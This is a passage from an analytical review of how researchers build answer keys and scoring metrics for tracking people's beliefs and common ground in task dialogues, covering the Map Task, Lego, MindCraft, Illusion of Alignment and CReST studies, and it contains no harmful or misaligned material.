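Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 annotate the whole corpus, giving it the five questions, both maps and a list of all the landmarks. To check its work, one of the researchers annotated three complete dialogues, containing 504 references, and discussed the ambiguous cases with the others. GPT-5 got at least one yes/no answer wrong for 28 of these references, or 5.6%. It did worst at judging whether the addressee had linked an expression to a particular landmark. It often missed cases where people showed this indirectly, for example by going on to use the landmark, rather than by repeating its name.

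An accuracy of 94.4% is good for a key of this size. But GPT-5's error rate of 5.6% is about three times the share of references that it labelled as misunderstood, which was 1.82%. If the three dialogues were typical, they would contain only about nine misunderstandings, too few to show how reliably GPT-5 recognises them. Only one person wrote the reference answers, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed with them.

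GPT-5 also missed a misunderstanding that lasted nearly half of one dialogue, in which the giver mistook the end of the route for the start. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to an "omniscient bias". GPT-5 could see both maps, so it overestimated how much each person knew about the other's and treated the contradictions between them as noise. The students who watched the CReST videos faced a similar risk, because they too knew more than either participant.

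These errors matter more when researchers use the key to test other models, because a model scores higher if it repeats GPT-5's mistakes than if it avoids them. Models from the same company, or trained on similar data, may well make some of the same mistakes. The problem is greatest for models better than GPT-5, since errors in the key will make up a growing share of their apparent errors as models improve.

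Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky have already used the key in this way. They gave three models either one participant's map or both, and report that all three did better with one map. When judging whether an expression was ambiguous, Qwen 3.6 was right 95.5% of the time with only the giver's map and 72.5% with both. They acknowledge that this question is easy with the giver's map alone, because the model only has to check whether the landmark appears twice.

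The harder question was whether the two people had different landmarks in mind. Qwen 3.6 was right in 64.5% of cases with the giver's map, 68.2% with the follower's and 62.5% with both. The differences are small, and accuracy is a poor guide because the model was most accurate with the follower's map but correctly identified very few of the real mismatches. The results fit the idea that seeing everything makes it harder to judge what each person knows. But the answers counted as correct came from GPT-5, which had seen both maps itself.

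### A structure that everyone can see

Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, tried to reduce the reliance on an observer's judgment. In their task, three directors and a builder sit around a table with large Lego blocks, which only the builder may touch. The target structure is three blocks wide, deep and high. Each director has a tablet showing one side of it, but doesn't know which side. The directors talk or gesture to combine their views and tell the builder what to do. They finish when all three agree that the structure matches their tablets.

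The researchers recorded 33 groups and fully annotated ten. Two people separately used the video to annotate the speech, gestures and block placements. They also judged whether each participant accepted, doubted or rejected each statement about the blocks, such as that a red block was on top of a green one. Their agreement on these belief labels was high, with an average kappa of 0.809. Neither the CReST key nor the Map Task key has a comparable figure for agreement between two independent annotators.

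High agreement between the two annotators doesn't mean their labels are right. Both watched the same video from one camera, and both may have mistaken a director's polite nod for acceptance.

To get from individual beliefs to what the group had in common, the researchers wrote a program based on three rules:

- **Seeing is believing.** People believe what they can see. If the builder puts a red block on a green one in front of a director, she believes that it is there.
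- **Acting is believing.** What people do shows what they intend. By placing the block, the builder shows that he means it to go there.
- **Saying is believing.** What people say shows what they believe. A director who says that the red block goes on the green one believes that it does.

When two or more people accept the same statement, the program adds it to their common ground. If one of them expresses doubt, the program removes that person from the group that shares the belief. If someone rejects the statement, the program deletes the shared belief.

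Each of these rules can fail. A director may be looking at her tablet when the builder places a block, or another block may hide it from her. The builder may put a block down just to see whether anyone objects. A director may say "okay" to keep things moving. The rule for rejection is a particular problem because the program deletes the belief for everyone when one person says a block is wrong, even though the other two may still agree about it.

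The program's definition of common ground is also looser than Clark's, because it requires only matching beliefs. The difference will often be small when everyone at a table can see and hear the others. It is larger when two directors silently reach the same conclusion from their own tablets, although the program would detect this only if they showed it somehow.

### Checking beliefs against blocks

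The structure on the table provided an independent check. Zhu and colleagues argue that the group must discuss and accept each block's position, so the structure at any moment reflects what its members have agreed on. Observers can also establish the blocks' positions much more easily than people's beliefs. The two annotators' average kappa for the blocks' positions was 0.893.

The researchers measured how well two lists of statements matched with the Dice coefficient:

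Dice = 2 × (statements in both lists) / (statements in list A + statements in list B)

The score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical lists. If a model lists four block positions, the real structure has six, and three are in both lists, the score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. The model loses points both for leaving out real blocks and for adding blocks that aren't in the structure.

They tested two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, as well as GPT-5-mini, with the full GPT-5 filling in where GPT-5-mini left out answers. In two experiments, the models had to work out the structure, either from the builder's actions alone or from the speech, gestures and actions together. In another, they had to list the group's common ground, and the researchers compared their lists with the program's. The program's own common ground was also scored as a prediction of the structure. These are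 the average scores for nine groups, leaving out one that failed the task:

| Task | Llama | Qwen | GPT-5-mini / GPT-5 | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure from actions, each turn | 0.219 | 0.276 | 0.382 | – |
| Structure from actions, whole dialogue | 0.049 | 0.107 | 0.159 | – |
| Structure from all annotations, each turn | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.029 | 0.062 |
| Structure from all annotations, whole dialogue | 0.471 | 0.668 | 0.250 | 0.369 |
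| Match with the program's common ground, each turn | 0.140 | 0.115 | 0.288 | – |
| Match with the program's common ground, whole dialogue | 0.221 | 0.138 | 0.363 | – |

The GPT models did best when given only the actions and worst when given the full annotations, which surprised Zhu and colleagues. The answer format, which changed with the input, may be part of the reason. The models filled in a three-by-three grid for each director's view when given the actions, but listed the spatial relations between blocks when given the full annotations. A model could identify a block's position correctly and still lose points for describing it in the wrong way, so the two experiments are hard to compare.

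The more important problem is that the program's list, which served as the answer key in the common-ground experiment, may be inaccurate. By the end of the dialogue, the program's common ground matched the real structure with a score of only 0.369, while Qwen's prediction of the structure scored 0.668. Qwen scored 0.138 against the program's list, but that low score could mean that either Qwen or the program had misjudged what the group believed.

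Group 9, the easiest group to follow, shows the same difficulty. At the end of its dialogue, Qwen's prediction of the structure scored 0.903 and the program's scored 0.889, so both were close to the actual structure. But an accurate prediction of the structure was not enough to determine what the four people jointly believed about the blocks. When the models listed this common ground, none scored above 0.43 against the program's list for the whole dialogue.

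Group 7 never built a correct structure and took almost 54 minutes, compared with an average of seven minutes for the others. Qwen and the GPT models scored a perfect 1 for matching the program's common ground for this group. The participants were so confused that the program found very little common ground, and the models' lists were also short or empty. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise when a group has little in common. That may be true, but one group is little evidence, and a model that found no beliefs for some other reason would have got the same score.

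Group 7 also shows the limits of using the structure as a check. There were blocks on the table throughout, although the group shared little understanding. Even in a successful group, a director may doubt a block that she has let the builder leave in place, or two directors may have agreed on a block that the builder has not placed yet. In both cases the structure would differ from the group's beliefs, and a program that identified those beliefs correctly would lose points. To find out whether the program was wrong about the beliefs, someone would have to ask the directors what they believed while the group was still building.

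## Answer keys taken from the participants themselves

Researchers can also ask the participants what they believe and use their replies as the answer key, so no outside observer has to infer what a director meant by "okay". But people do not always know what they believe, and asking them can change it. One research team questioned players during a game, and another questioned participants after a meeting.

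### A game that stops every 75 seconds

In *MINDCRAFT*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) had pairs of people play a modified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. Each pair had to make a particular block in seven to eleven steps, by hitting existing blocks with the right tool or stacking two of them together. Each player had only part of the recipe and a tool that worked on only some of the blocks. For example, only one player might know how to make yellow wool, and only the other might know what it was for. They could communicate only by typing messages.

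Every 75 seconds the game paused, and both players answered three questions. Whenever one player got a question about herself, her partner got the same question about her:

| Subject | One player's question | Her partner's question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed task | Have you made blue wool? | Has the other player made blue wool? | Yes, no, maybe |
| Knowledge | Do you know how to make yellow wool? | Does the other player know how to make yellow wool? | Yes, no, maybe |
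| Current task | What are you making right now? | What is the other player making right now? | 21 materials or "not sure" |

The researchers recorded 100 games, which lasted a little over seven minutes on average and had about four pauses each.

Because the questions come in pairs, researchers can measure agreement without making any judgment, by checking whether the two answers match. Bara and colleagues call a match "common ground", although it falls short of Clark's definition because the players may not know that they agree.

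Agreement about completed tasks stayed at around 80% throughout the game. Agreement about what a player knew rose as the game went on, and agreement about what a player was making rose most, from about 12% at the start to over 60% at the end. Bara and colleagues conclude that partners' beliefs about each other become more alike the longer they work together.

The 80% and the 12% are not directly comparable, because two people who guess will match far more often with three possible answers than with 22. Players can also see whether a block exists, so the question about completed tasks is mostly about the game rather than about anyone's mind. The rise in agreement about the current task is more interesting, but some of it may occur because players have little left to make near the end of a game.

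Talking seems to have helped. Pairs who disagreed about the current task had exchanged significantly fewer messages in the 75 seconds before the question than pairs who agreed. In a pilot of 32 games, players who had the same complete recipe and the same tools exchanged ten messages on average and agreed about the current task only 17.6% of the time. Players who differed in both exchanged 28 messages on average and agreed 30.8% of the time. These figures are rough, with only eight games of each kind, but they make sense because a player who can do everything herself has little reason to find out what her partner is doing.

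### Predicting a player's answers

Bara and colleagues also trained small neural networks to take the place of one player. Each network received that player's part of the recipe, plus the chat, the player's video, or both, up to the pause. It then had to predict how the partner would answer questions about himself.

They scored the predictions with a measure called F1. For an answer such as "yes", precision is the share of the network's "yes" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the real "yes" answers that it predicts. F1 combines the two:

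F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated F1 for each possible answer and averaged the results, giving more weight to common answers. A perfect score is 100.

Several later studies used the same data. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023) added 60 games and labelled each message by its purpose, such as asking for a recipe. *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) redesigned the network to treat the recipe as a graph of connected materials. *Multimodal LLM for Theory of Mind Modeling in Collaborative Tasks* (Thewes, 2024), a master's thesis, trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, on the games.

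| Predictor | Completed task | Knowledge | Current task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 38.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 |
| Always the most common answer | 35.0 | 54.1 | 5.3 |
| Bara and colleagues, 2021, best network for each question | 53.6 | 49.1 | 8.5 |
| Bara and colleagues, 2023, best network for each question | 59.3 | 57.6 | 14.9 |
| Bortoletto and colleagues, with chat and video | 58.9 | 57.5 | 12.1 |
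| Thewes, with chat only | 65.1 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| People | 67.0 | 58.0 | 46.0 |

On the first two questions, Mistral came close to the human scores or passed them. But the human score for knowledge is only 58.0, and a program that always answers "yes" gets 54.1. A question on which people score only slightly higher than that program is a poor test of theory of mind, even if its answer key is trustworthy.

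The current-task question is much better in this respect, because people score 46.0, while always giving the most common answer scores only 5.3. Mistral scored 31.0 in 2024, well below people. It is a tiny model by 2026 standards, so that gap is weak evidence about current systems.

Thewes also trained a version of the model with video and then replaced the video with random noise. The scores hardly changed, so the model was getting nothing useful from the video. Thewes suspects that the video sampling missed the few moments that mattered.

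### Whether the players' answers are any use

If these questions cover what a good partner needs to know, the answers should help with the task. Bara and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having networks predict, at the end of a game, which recipe steps each player had been missing at the start. They first trained other networks to predict the partner's answers, then passed on what those networks had learned. Adding information about the partner's current task and the purpose of the messages raised the score for finding the partner's missing steps from 71.3 to 75.0. Adding information about the current task alone raised the score for a player's own missing steps from 17.0 to 21.0. Oddly, adding all the available information helped less, giving 73.5 and 17.4.

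Bortoletto and colleagues doubted that theory of mind explained much of the improvement. Their redesigned network roughly doubled the score for a player's own missing steps, but information about the partner's answers made no significant difference, either in that network or in the earlier one when they retrained it.

Bortoletto and colleagues then replaced the predicted answers with the players' real answers. This should have helped if poor predictions were the problem, but in almost every comparison the networks did about as well without any answers at all. The researchers also found that networks trained only to find missing steps contained enough information to predict the players' answers about knowledge roughly as well as networks trained for that purpose, and to predict the current task better. They conclude that the networks had probably learned other patterns in the data, with no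 visible connection to mental states.

The result of the experiment with true answers may reflect the questions more than the networks. A pause reveals whether a player thinks she can make one particular material, while the final task concerns every step in the recipe. Knowing that she can make yellow wool reveals little about the other steps. Understanding a partner may therefore still be useful, even in this game, but the result shows that a program can do well on a task that seems to call for theory of mind without using the players' reported beliefs. A trace could have the same weakness if most of its entries follow from the state of the task.

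### Agreement that hides a disagreement

The researchers chose the topics of MindCraft's questions in advance, which doesn't work if nobody knows where the misunderstanding is. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to "go learn Torch" before debugging some software. The engineer agrees. The lead means Lua-Torch, an old system that the client still uses, but the engineer spends the week on its modern successor, PyTorch. If someone had asked them after the meeting whether they agreed, both would have said yes.

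Liu and colleagues call this an illusion of alignment, where "alignment" means agreement between people. In their formal definition, what a person takes away from a conversation depends on the transcript and on three other things: a public profile, such as the person's job; a private agenda of goals that the person doesn't mention; and tacit assumptions, which seem too obvious to mention. Let *c*ᵢ(*x*) stand for what person *i* would take to be settled on some issue *x* once the conversation is over. The hidden disagreements are then

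*M* = {*x* : *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≠ *c*ⱼ(*x*) for some pair of people *i* and *j*}

An illusion of alignment occurs if the conversation ends in apparent agreement but *M* is not empty. In the example, *x* is the software to learn. The definition compares the two people's beliefs with each other rather than with the facts, so neither person has to be wrong about Torch. Each is wrong about what the other thinks, like the two people in the map task who had different parked vans in mind.

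To find such disagreements, a language model reads the transcript and the public profiles and writes a few multiple-choice questions. For the Torch conversation, one question might be which software the engineer should study, with Lua-Torch and PyTorch as options. The participants answer separately. If they choose different options, the question may have exposed a disagreement without anyone having to interpret their words.

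A further check removes questions where the participants' answers differ because of confusing wording, where they had already discussed the matter openly, or where an earlier question had exposed the same disagreement. After real meetings, the participants do this check themselves.

This method can reveal disagreements that participants haven't noticed, because it asks them what they thought they were agreeing to. But a question may introduce a distinction that a participant had never considered. Someone who agreed to check "the last two weeks" of data may not have thought about whether that meant the last 14 days or the last complete fortnight on record. If asked to choose, she will pick one, but she may have formed that opinion on the spot.

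### Disagreements planted in advance

To test models on a large scale, Liu and colleagues needed conversations whose hidden disagreements they already knew. They had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, invent two characters for each meeting and two to four points on which the characters unknowingly disagreed, then write the dialogue. The set has 1,200 conversations for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing.

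In one dialogue, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, discuss software that detects insider trading. Both want to reduce "redundant output". Nina means that analysts keep getting separate cases about the same story, while Leo means repeated links in the underlying data. They part on good terms, but each has agreed to fix a different problem.

Another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answered the questions about these conversations in place of real people. It answered as each character in turn, with that character's private agenda, assumptions and thoughts in its instructions. GPT-5.4 then decided which of the differing answers matched a planted disagreement. Here precision is the share of a model's questions that expose a planted disagreement, and recall is the share of planted disagreements that its questions expose. Questions that revealed a genuine disagreement nobody had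 planted did not count for or against the model.

Simulated participants are cheap and consistent. When the researchers asked them the same questions five times, about 97% of the answers matched the most common one. But unlike people, the simulated characters never forget what they meant or make up their minds while answering, because their beliefs are written in a text that the model can consult.

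GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models the researchers tested without special training, with an F1 of 49.5. It had scored 32.2 when they asked it to list the hidden disagreements directly. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write better questions. Its score rose from 28.0 to 51.8, which is not significantly different from GPT-5.4's.

Liu and colleagues then gave three of the models the characters' private information:

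| Information given to the question writer | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and public profiles | 49.5 | 43.0 | 28.0 |
| Also each speaker's thoughts at every turn | 74.1 | 75.4 | 50.9 |
| Also private agendas and assumptions, without thoughts | 82.0 | 82.0 | 75.8 |
| All of these | 84.4 | 82.1 | 76.4 |

They infer from this that finding hidden disagreements is "fundamentally a Theory-of-Mind task", because a model has to recover each person's private perspective.

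### Missing information or missing insight

The models may have failed to find the information because it was not in the transcript. This explanation is simpler and fits the results at least as well. Liu and colleagues had instructed GPT-5.4 to keep each character's interpretation out of the dialogue and confine it to the character's private thoughts. A second check sent dialogues back for rewriting if a careful listener might have noticed the problem.

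The private text restores the information those instructions had kept out, and the simulated participants answer from it. A model that has this text can look up what Nina and Leo each mean, then offer the two meanings as options A and B. That takes reading comprehension but little inference about what anyone is thinking.

Qwen3-8B's results suggest the same thing. This small model scored 76.4 with the private text, far above GPT-5.4's 49.5 without it. If Qwen had mainly lacked the ability to reason about minds, adding that text to its prompt should not have helped so much.

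Some of the planted disagreements seem impossible to infer. In one conversation, two people at an investment firm agree to run an "internal pilot". One means a simulated portfolio and the other means investing the firm's own money. Liu and colleagues write that the transcript "offers no evidence either way". A reader with excellent theory of mind could suspect that the phrase was ambiguous, but could not know what either person meant.

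Missing information can't explain everything, though. The nine models all read the same transcripts and profiles, yet their scores ranged from 28.0 to 49.5, and training nearly doubled Qwen's score without giving it more information about the characters. The profiles and the characters' wording do offer clues. A product manager who complains about redundant output is probably thinking of her users, while a data scientist who does so is probably thinking of his data. Inferring this takes a little theory of mind, or at least knowledge of how people in different jobs think.

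Part of the improvement came from better question writing. Of the disagreements that Qwen found only after training, 54% concerned points its earlier questions had covered, but with options that failed to separate the two characters. A model can also write a good question without attributing a belief to anybody. If it identifies two plausible meanings of "internal pilot" and offers both as options, the participants' answers show which of them holds which view.

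A more direct test would ask the model to predict each participant's choice before they answer. Researchers could also mark the disagreements that a careful reader had some chance of inferring and score those separately. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz draw the same distinction between missing perceptual information and faulty inference. Without that distinction, the rise from 49.5 to 84.4 mainly measures how much the transcripts leave out.

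### Eighteen real meetings

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on 18 working meetings, most of them about research or software, with 43 participants. The meetings lasted 9 to 90 minutes. Three models wrote questions from the transcript alone, without the participants' profiles. The participants answered separately, without knowing which model had written each question. They then saw where their answers differed and judged whether each difference was a genuine disagreement that the meeting had left unresolved.

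The trained model found 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting. That figure counts a disagreement if at least one participant confirmed it, and it falls under stricter rules:

| Who had to confirm the disagreement | Qwen3-8B, untrained | GPT-5.4 | Trained 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| A majority | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Everyone | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

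Liu and colleagues defend the loosest rule, arguing that sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognise the disagreement. That is possible, but a participant who sees two different answers on a screen may also conclude too readily that the difference matters. The strictest rule counts only disagreements that everyone present accepted as real. It gives the safest figure, which is still more than one per meeting.

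The trained model's lead over both of the others is statistically significant under all three rules, which is good evidence that it had learned more than the habits of GPT-5.4's invented characters. The real disagreements were less often about words than the Torch example suggests. Only 18.1% involved one term with two meanings. The largest group, at 31.9%, involved people who shared a goal but had different standards for whether they had reached it.

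It is harder to say how many of these disagreements existed before anyone asked. The researchers did not ask any participant the same question twice, so there is no human figure to compare with the simulated characters' 97% consistency. They also did not follow the teams to see whether the disagreements caused trouble. Even so, people who had been in the meeting vouched for these disagreements, which no outside observer could do.

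### What the questions do to the answers

Asking players about their beliefs during a task records those beliefs while they are fresh, but it can also change them. A player who has to say what her partner is making may realise that she has no idea, and ask him as soon as the game resumes. Pairs in MindCraft played up to five games together, so they soon knew which questions to expect and had a reason to keep track of the answers. The questions may therefore have caused some of the rise in agreement. A comparison with pairs who played without interruptions would help to settle this, but Bara and colleagues had no such pairs because they measured agreement during the pauses.

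The problem would be worse in the CReST search, where the most revealing moments come when one partner is wrong and doesn't know it. If a researcher stopped the search to ask the director whether the searcher had emptied one of the nonexistent blue boxes, the director might well check with her and learn of his mistake. The researcher then couldn't see how long his false belief would have lasted.

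Questioning participants only at the end, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids interrupting the conversation. But participants then have to remember what they thought earlier, and may confuse it with what they think now. A director who discovered in the sixth minute that his map was wrong would struggle to say what he believed in the third. Questions at the end work well for finding out what people took away from a conversation, but they can't replace a record of their beliefs that is updated with every utterance.

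Even prompt and honest answers can mislead. A player who has the recipe wrong may sincerely answer "yes" to "Do you know how to make yellow wool?" If her partner has noticed her mistake and answers that she doesn't know, the two answers count as a mismatch, although he understands her situation better than she does. Players can also be vague about their intentions. According to Thewes, the most common answer in the test data about a player's current task was "not sure". Players may have been between jobs or waiting for a message, but an answer key full of "not sure" is of limited use for testing whether a model can infer goals.

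Self-reports are also sparse. Four pauses with three questions for each of two players produce about 24 answers per game, whereas a trace of an average CReST dialogue has roughly 1,700 fields, far too many to fill in by interrupting people. A few well-chosen questions could still serve as a check on a key that observers wrote. Researchers could stop some pairs once, at an unexpected moment, ask both partners what they believe and what they think the other believes, and compare the answers with the observers' entries for that turn. A single interruption would do little to disturb the dialogue before it, and the answers would test the second-order entries, for which video offers the least evidence.

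## How two traces are compared and scored

To score a trace against an answer key, researchers have to decide what counts as a mistake and how heavily to penalize each one. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz have the judge model sort the discrepancies between a trace and the key into four types, and the score depends on the number of discrepancies.

### Four types of discrepancy

| Type | Meaning | Example from the key | Example from the trace |
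|---|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | The trace contains the opposite of a belief in the key | The searcher believes there is a pink box in room 3 | The searcher believes there is no pink box in room 3 |
| False belief | The trace contains a different belief, which is wrong according to the key | The director believes there is a pink box in room 3 | The director believes there is a green box in room 3 |
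| Unsupported belief | The key neither confirms nor rules out an entry in the trace | No change | The director believes that the searcher has seen the pink box |
| Omission | The trace leaves out an entry in the key | The director's goal is for the searcher to go to the pink box in room 3 | No change |

Despite their names, these types also cover goals and commitments. A "false belief" here is a mistake by whoever wrote the trace, not by the searcher or the director. If the director believes there is a blue box when there is none, a trace that records his belief is correct.

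The table lists the types from most to least severe, as Kowalyshyn and Scheutz rank them. They put contradictions and false beliefs at the top because anyone who acted on them would misunderstand the state of the task. Unsupported beliefs come next because they add noise and might mislead someone later. Omissions come last because they don't introduce errors, although Kowalyshyn and Scheutz accept that leaving out something important can still do harm.

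Which errors matter most depends on the task. When the experimenter adds the pink boxes with three minutes left, a trace that omits the director's new goal leaves out the most important event in the dialogue. In another version of the paper, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz give the example of two rescuers who each wrongly believe that the other will look after a wounded person. That second-order mistake could be fatal, but a similar one might not matter between people whose jobs don't depend on each other. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz therefore let researchers choose their own weights.

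### From counts to a score

The calculation has three steps. The first adds up the discrepancies in one trace of one dialogue:

*r* = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*F* + *w*₃*U* + *w*₄*O*

*B*, *F*, *U* and *O* are the numbers of belief contradictions, false beliefs, unsupported beliefs and omissions, and each *w* is a weight. Because longer dialogues offer more chances to make mistakes, the next step divides by the number of utterances, *N*:

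*s* = *r* / *N*

The last step converts this rate to a scale from 0 to 1, on which higher is better:

*S* = 1 − (*s* − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / (*s*ₘₐₓ − *s*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *s*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest rates across all 24 traces that the study compared with the key. Three models and one pair of human readers each produced a trace for each of six dialogues.

Take the trace of Dialogue 1 by o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. It has 30 contradictions, 6 false beliefs, 86 unsupported beliefs and 55 omissions. With every weight set to 1, *r* is 177. The dialogue has 173 utterances, so *s* = 177/173 = 1.023, or about one discrepancy per utterance. The lowest rate in the study is o3-mini's own on Dialogue 2, 120/147 = 0.816. The highest is that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on Dialogue 3, 745/225 = 3.311. Therefore

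*S* = 1 − (1.023 − 0.816) / (3.311 − 0.816) = 0.917

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz publish the same score, but their table of counts lists 204 discrepancies for o3-mini on this dialogue, which would make the score 0.855. That total must be a mistake. When they checked the judge's findings for this trace by hand, they counted 155 correct and 22 wrong, which again adds up to 177.

The published scores weight all types of discrepancy equally, so the order of severity has no effect on them. Unequal weights could have changed the results considerably. On Dialogue 1, Google's Gemma has 186 discrepancies, only 5% more than o3-mini, but 121 of them are contradictions. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order of severity, Gemma's total would be 615, which is 68% higher than o3-mini's 365.

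### Contradictions that are hard to tell from false beliefs

The table above and the judge's prompt both define a contradiction as a conflict between the trace and the key. The prompt describes one annotator recording a belief and another recording its negation. But the text of the SIGDIAL paper defines a contradiction as a conflict between the searcher's beliefs and the director's, for example when she believes the green box is in room 3 and he believes it is in room 2.

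That definition does not work for scoring because partners often disagree, and a good trace should record their disagreements. A trace could match the key in every field and still contain a "contradiction" in this sense. The prompt's definition avoids this problem, but its description of the traces could cause the same confusion. It introduces them as the mental models of "two agents in a dialogue", when both are accounts of the same pair of people.

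The prompt's examples cause further trouble:

| Type given in the prompt | Key | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | The searcher is at the cardboard box | The searcher is at room 1 |
| False belief | The searcher is in room *r* | The searcher is not in room *r* |

The labels appear to be swapped. "In room *r*" and "not in room *r*" are a belief and its negation, which is how the prompt defines a contradiction. "At the cardboard box" and "at room 1" can both be true, since the box may be in room 1. A judge that learned from this example could penalise a trace for correctly describing the searcher's position in different words. This could happen often, because people and models can describe the same position by naming either the room or a nearby object.

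Even with better examples, the two types would overlap, because any belief that contradicts the key is also false if the key counts as the truth. The prompt allows the judge to assign a discrepancy to more than one type. It refers to five types but lists only four.

This may explain why the judges reported only 51 false beliefs across all 24 comparisons, compared with 2,883 contradictions. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that outright errors are less likely when a reader can write "no change" instead of committing to a belief. But that option should also have reduced the number of contradictions, which make up 39% of all discrepancies. It seems more likely that the judges used "contradiction" for most errors that fit either category. If so, the scores are unaffected when the weights are equal, but the low count of false beliefs is not evidence that the models rarely attributed untrue beliefs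 to people.

### What the score rewards

A score of 1 means only that no other trace in the study had a lower rate of discrepancies. The one trace that received it, o3-mini's on Dialogue 2, has 120 discrepancies in 147 utterances.

A trace's score also depends on which other traces are in the study. If Kowalyshyn and Scheutz had left out Claude Sonnet 4, the highest rate would have been the human readers' 1.851 on Dialogue 6. Their score on that dialogue would have fallen from 0.585 to 0, and o3-mini's on Dialogue 1 from 0.917 to 0.800. A new model's score can be compared with the published ones only if *s*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘₐₓ are still the same. The plain rate *s* does not have this problem and would be easier to interpret.

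The rate also has problems, because one mistake can count several times. If a reader records the director's belief about the filing cabinet one utterance earlier than the key does, that counts as an unsupported belief at one turn and an omission at the next, even though the reader has understood the conversation. In the same example, the answer repeats one fact about the cabinet in four belief fields, so missing that fact could count as four omissions. Yet a wrong room may count only once, however long the error lasts, because both the trace and the key will show "no change" until somebody moves.

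The score also depends on how much a reader writes. Someone who adds that the searcher is still in the room with the two cubicles is probably right, but is marked as having an unsupported belief if the key doesn't mention it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that dividing by the number of utterances does not remove the effect of length. They say that a model that writes fewer updates may have fewer omissions, but this seems backwards, since writing less should produce more omissions and fewer unsupported beliefs.

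In the extreme case, a program could answer "no change" in every field without understanding any of the dialogue. Its only discrepancies would be omissions, one for each entry in the key. If the key had entries in 10% of its fields, the program would average 0.9 discrepancies per utterance and score 0.966, higher than 22 of the 24 published scores.

The key may well have more entries than that. The judge found 297 contradictions, false beliefs and omissions in Claude's trace of Dialogue 1, and each requires something in the key that the trace got wrong or left out. If all of them were real and separate, the program would score at most 0.64 on that dialogue. But more than a quarter of the judge's findings for this trace were wrong, so this is not a firm limit. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz could resolve this by counting the entries in the key. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how good a score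 of 0.9 is.

### Giving credit for correct entries

Dialogue state tracking poses a similar difficulty, because most fields in a booking system's record are empty at any moment. One measure, slot accuracy, gives credit for each field that a system correctly leaves empty. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) describes a case where a model scored about 96% on slot accuracy in the first two turns but got neither turn right.

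Aksu and Chen (2024), in *Granular Change Accuracy*, proposed scoring only changes to the record. Their four counts correspond closely to the types of discrepancy in a trace:

| Count | Key | Prediction | Closest type in a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed (*M*) | A change | No change | Omission |
| Overshot (*O*) | No change | A change | Unsupported belief |
| Wrong (*W*) | A change | A different change | Contradiction or false belief |
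| Correct (*C*) | A change | The same change | None |

The last row contains what the CReST score lacks. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz count mistakes but not correct entries, so a reader who writes a lot gets no credit for being right. With all four counts, researchers can calculate precision and recall:

Precision = *C* / (*C* + *W* + *O*)

Recall = *C* / (*C* + *W* + *M*)

Suppose the key has 200 entries. A model gets 150 right, gets 30 wrong, misses 20 and adds 160 that are not in the key. It has 210 discrepancies, so it would rank below the "no change" program, which has 200, on the CReST score. But the model's precision is 150/340, or 44%, and its recall is 150/200, or 75%, which gives an F1 of 56. The program's recall and F1 are both zero.

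Aksu and Chen also give partial credit for detecting that a field has changed, even if the new value is wrong. This would be useful for traces because it separates a model that detects no change after an "okay" from one that detects a change but gets wrong what the speaker has accepted. Researchers could also calculate precision and recall for each of the nine fields. Otherwise, good results on the searcher's position could hide poor results on second-order beliefs.

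Precision still penalises entries that are true but missing from the key. The method also still needs a judge to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list the beliefs of every character in 895 short stories, then used GPT-5 to match these lists with an answer key. The best model had an F1 of 61.63, a score that depends partly on how strictly the judge matches the sentences.

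The Dice coefficient, an overlap measure that Zhu and colleagues used for the Lego puzzle, is the same as F1 when one of the two lists is the key. *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (2024) recommends it because it takes account of the size of both lists. But it is undefined when both lists are empty, because the formula then divides zero by zero. *TRACE* (2025), which describes a system for tracking common ground live, plots such cases as zero, the same value as for two lists with nothing in common. A trace has many turns at which nothing changes, so it would be better to add up the matches over a whole dialogue than to average Dice scores turn by turn.

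### Scoring disagreements separately

Precision and recall would reveal a program that writes nothing, but they would not reveal one that copies each new fact into both partners' beliefs. To detect copying, researchers would have to examine the turns where the partners' beliefs differ separately from the rest.

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, show how much difference this makes. They used the Map Task key that GPT-5 had written, and asked models whether the two people had the same landmark in mind at each reference. The right answer was "no" if they had different landmarks in mind or had not yet settled on one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, and for a program that always answers "yes":

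| References scored | Dialogue only | Dialogue and both maps | Dialogue and blank images | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% | 73.7% | 41.2% | 72.1% |
| Aligned | 59.0% | 82.2% | 22.0% | 100% |
| Pending | 69.1% | 52.3% | 91.3% | 0% |
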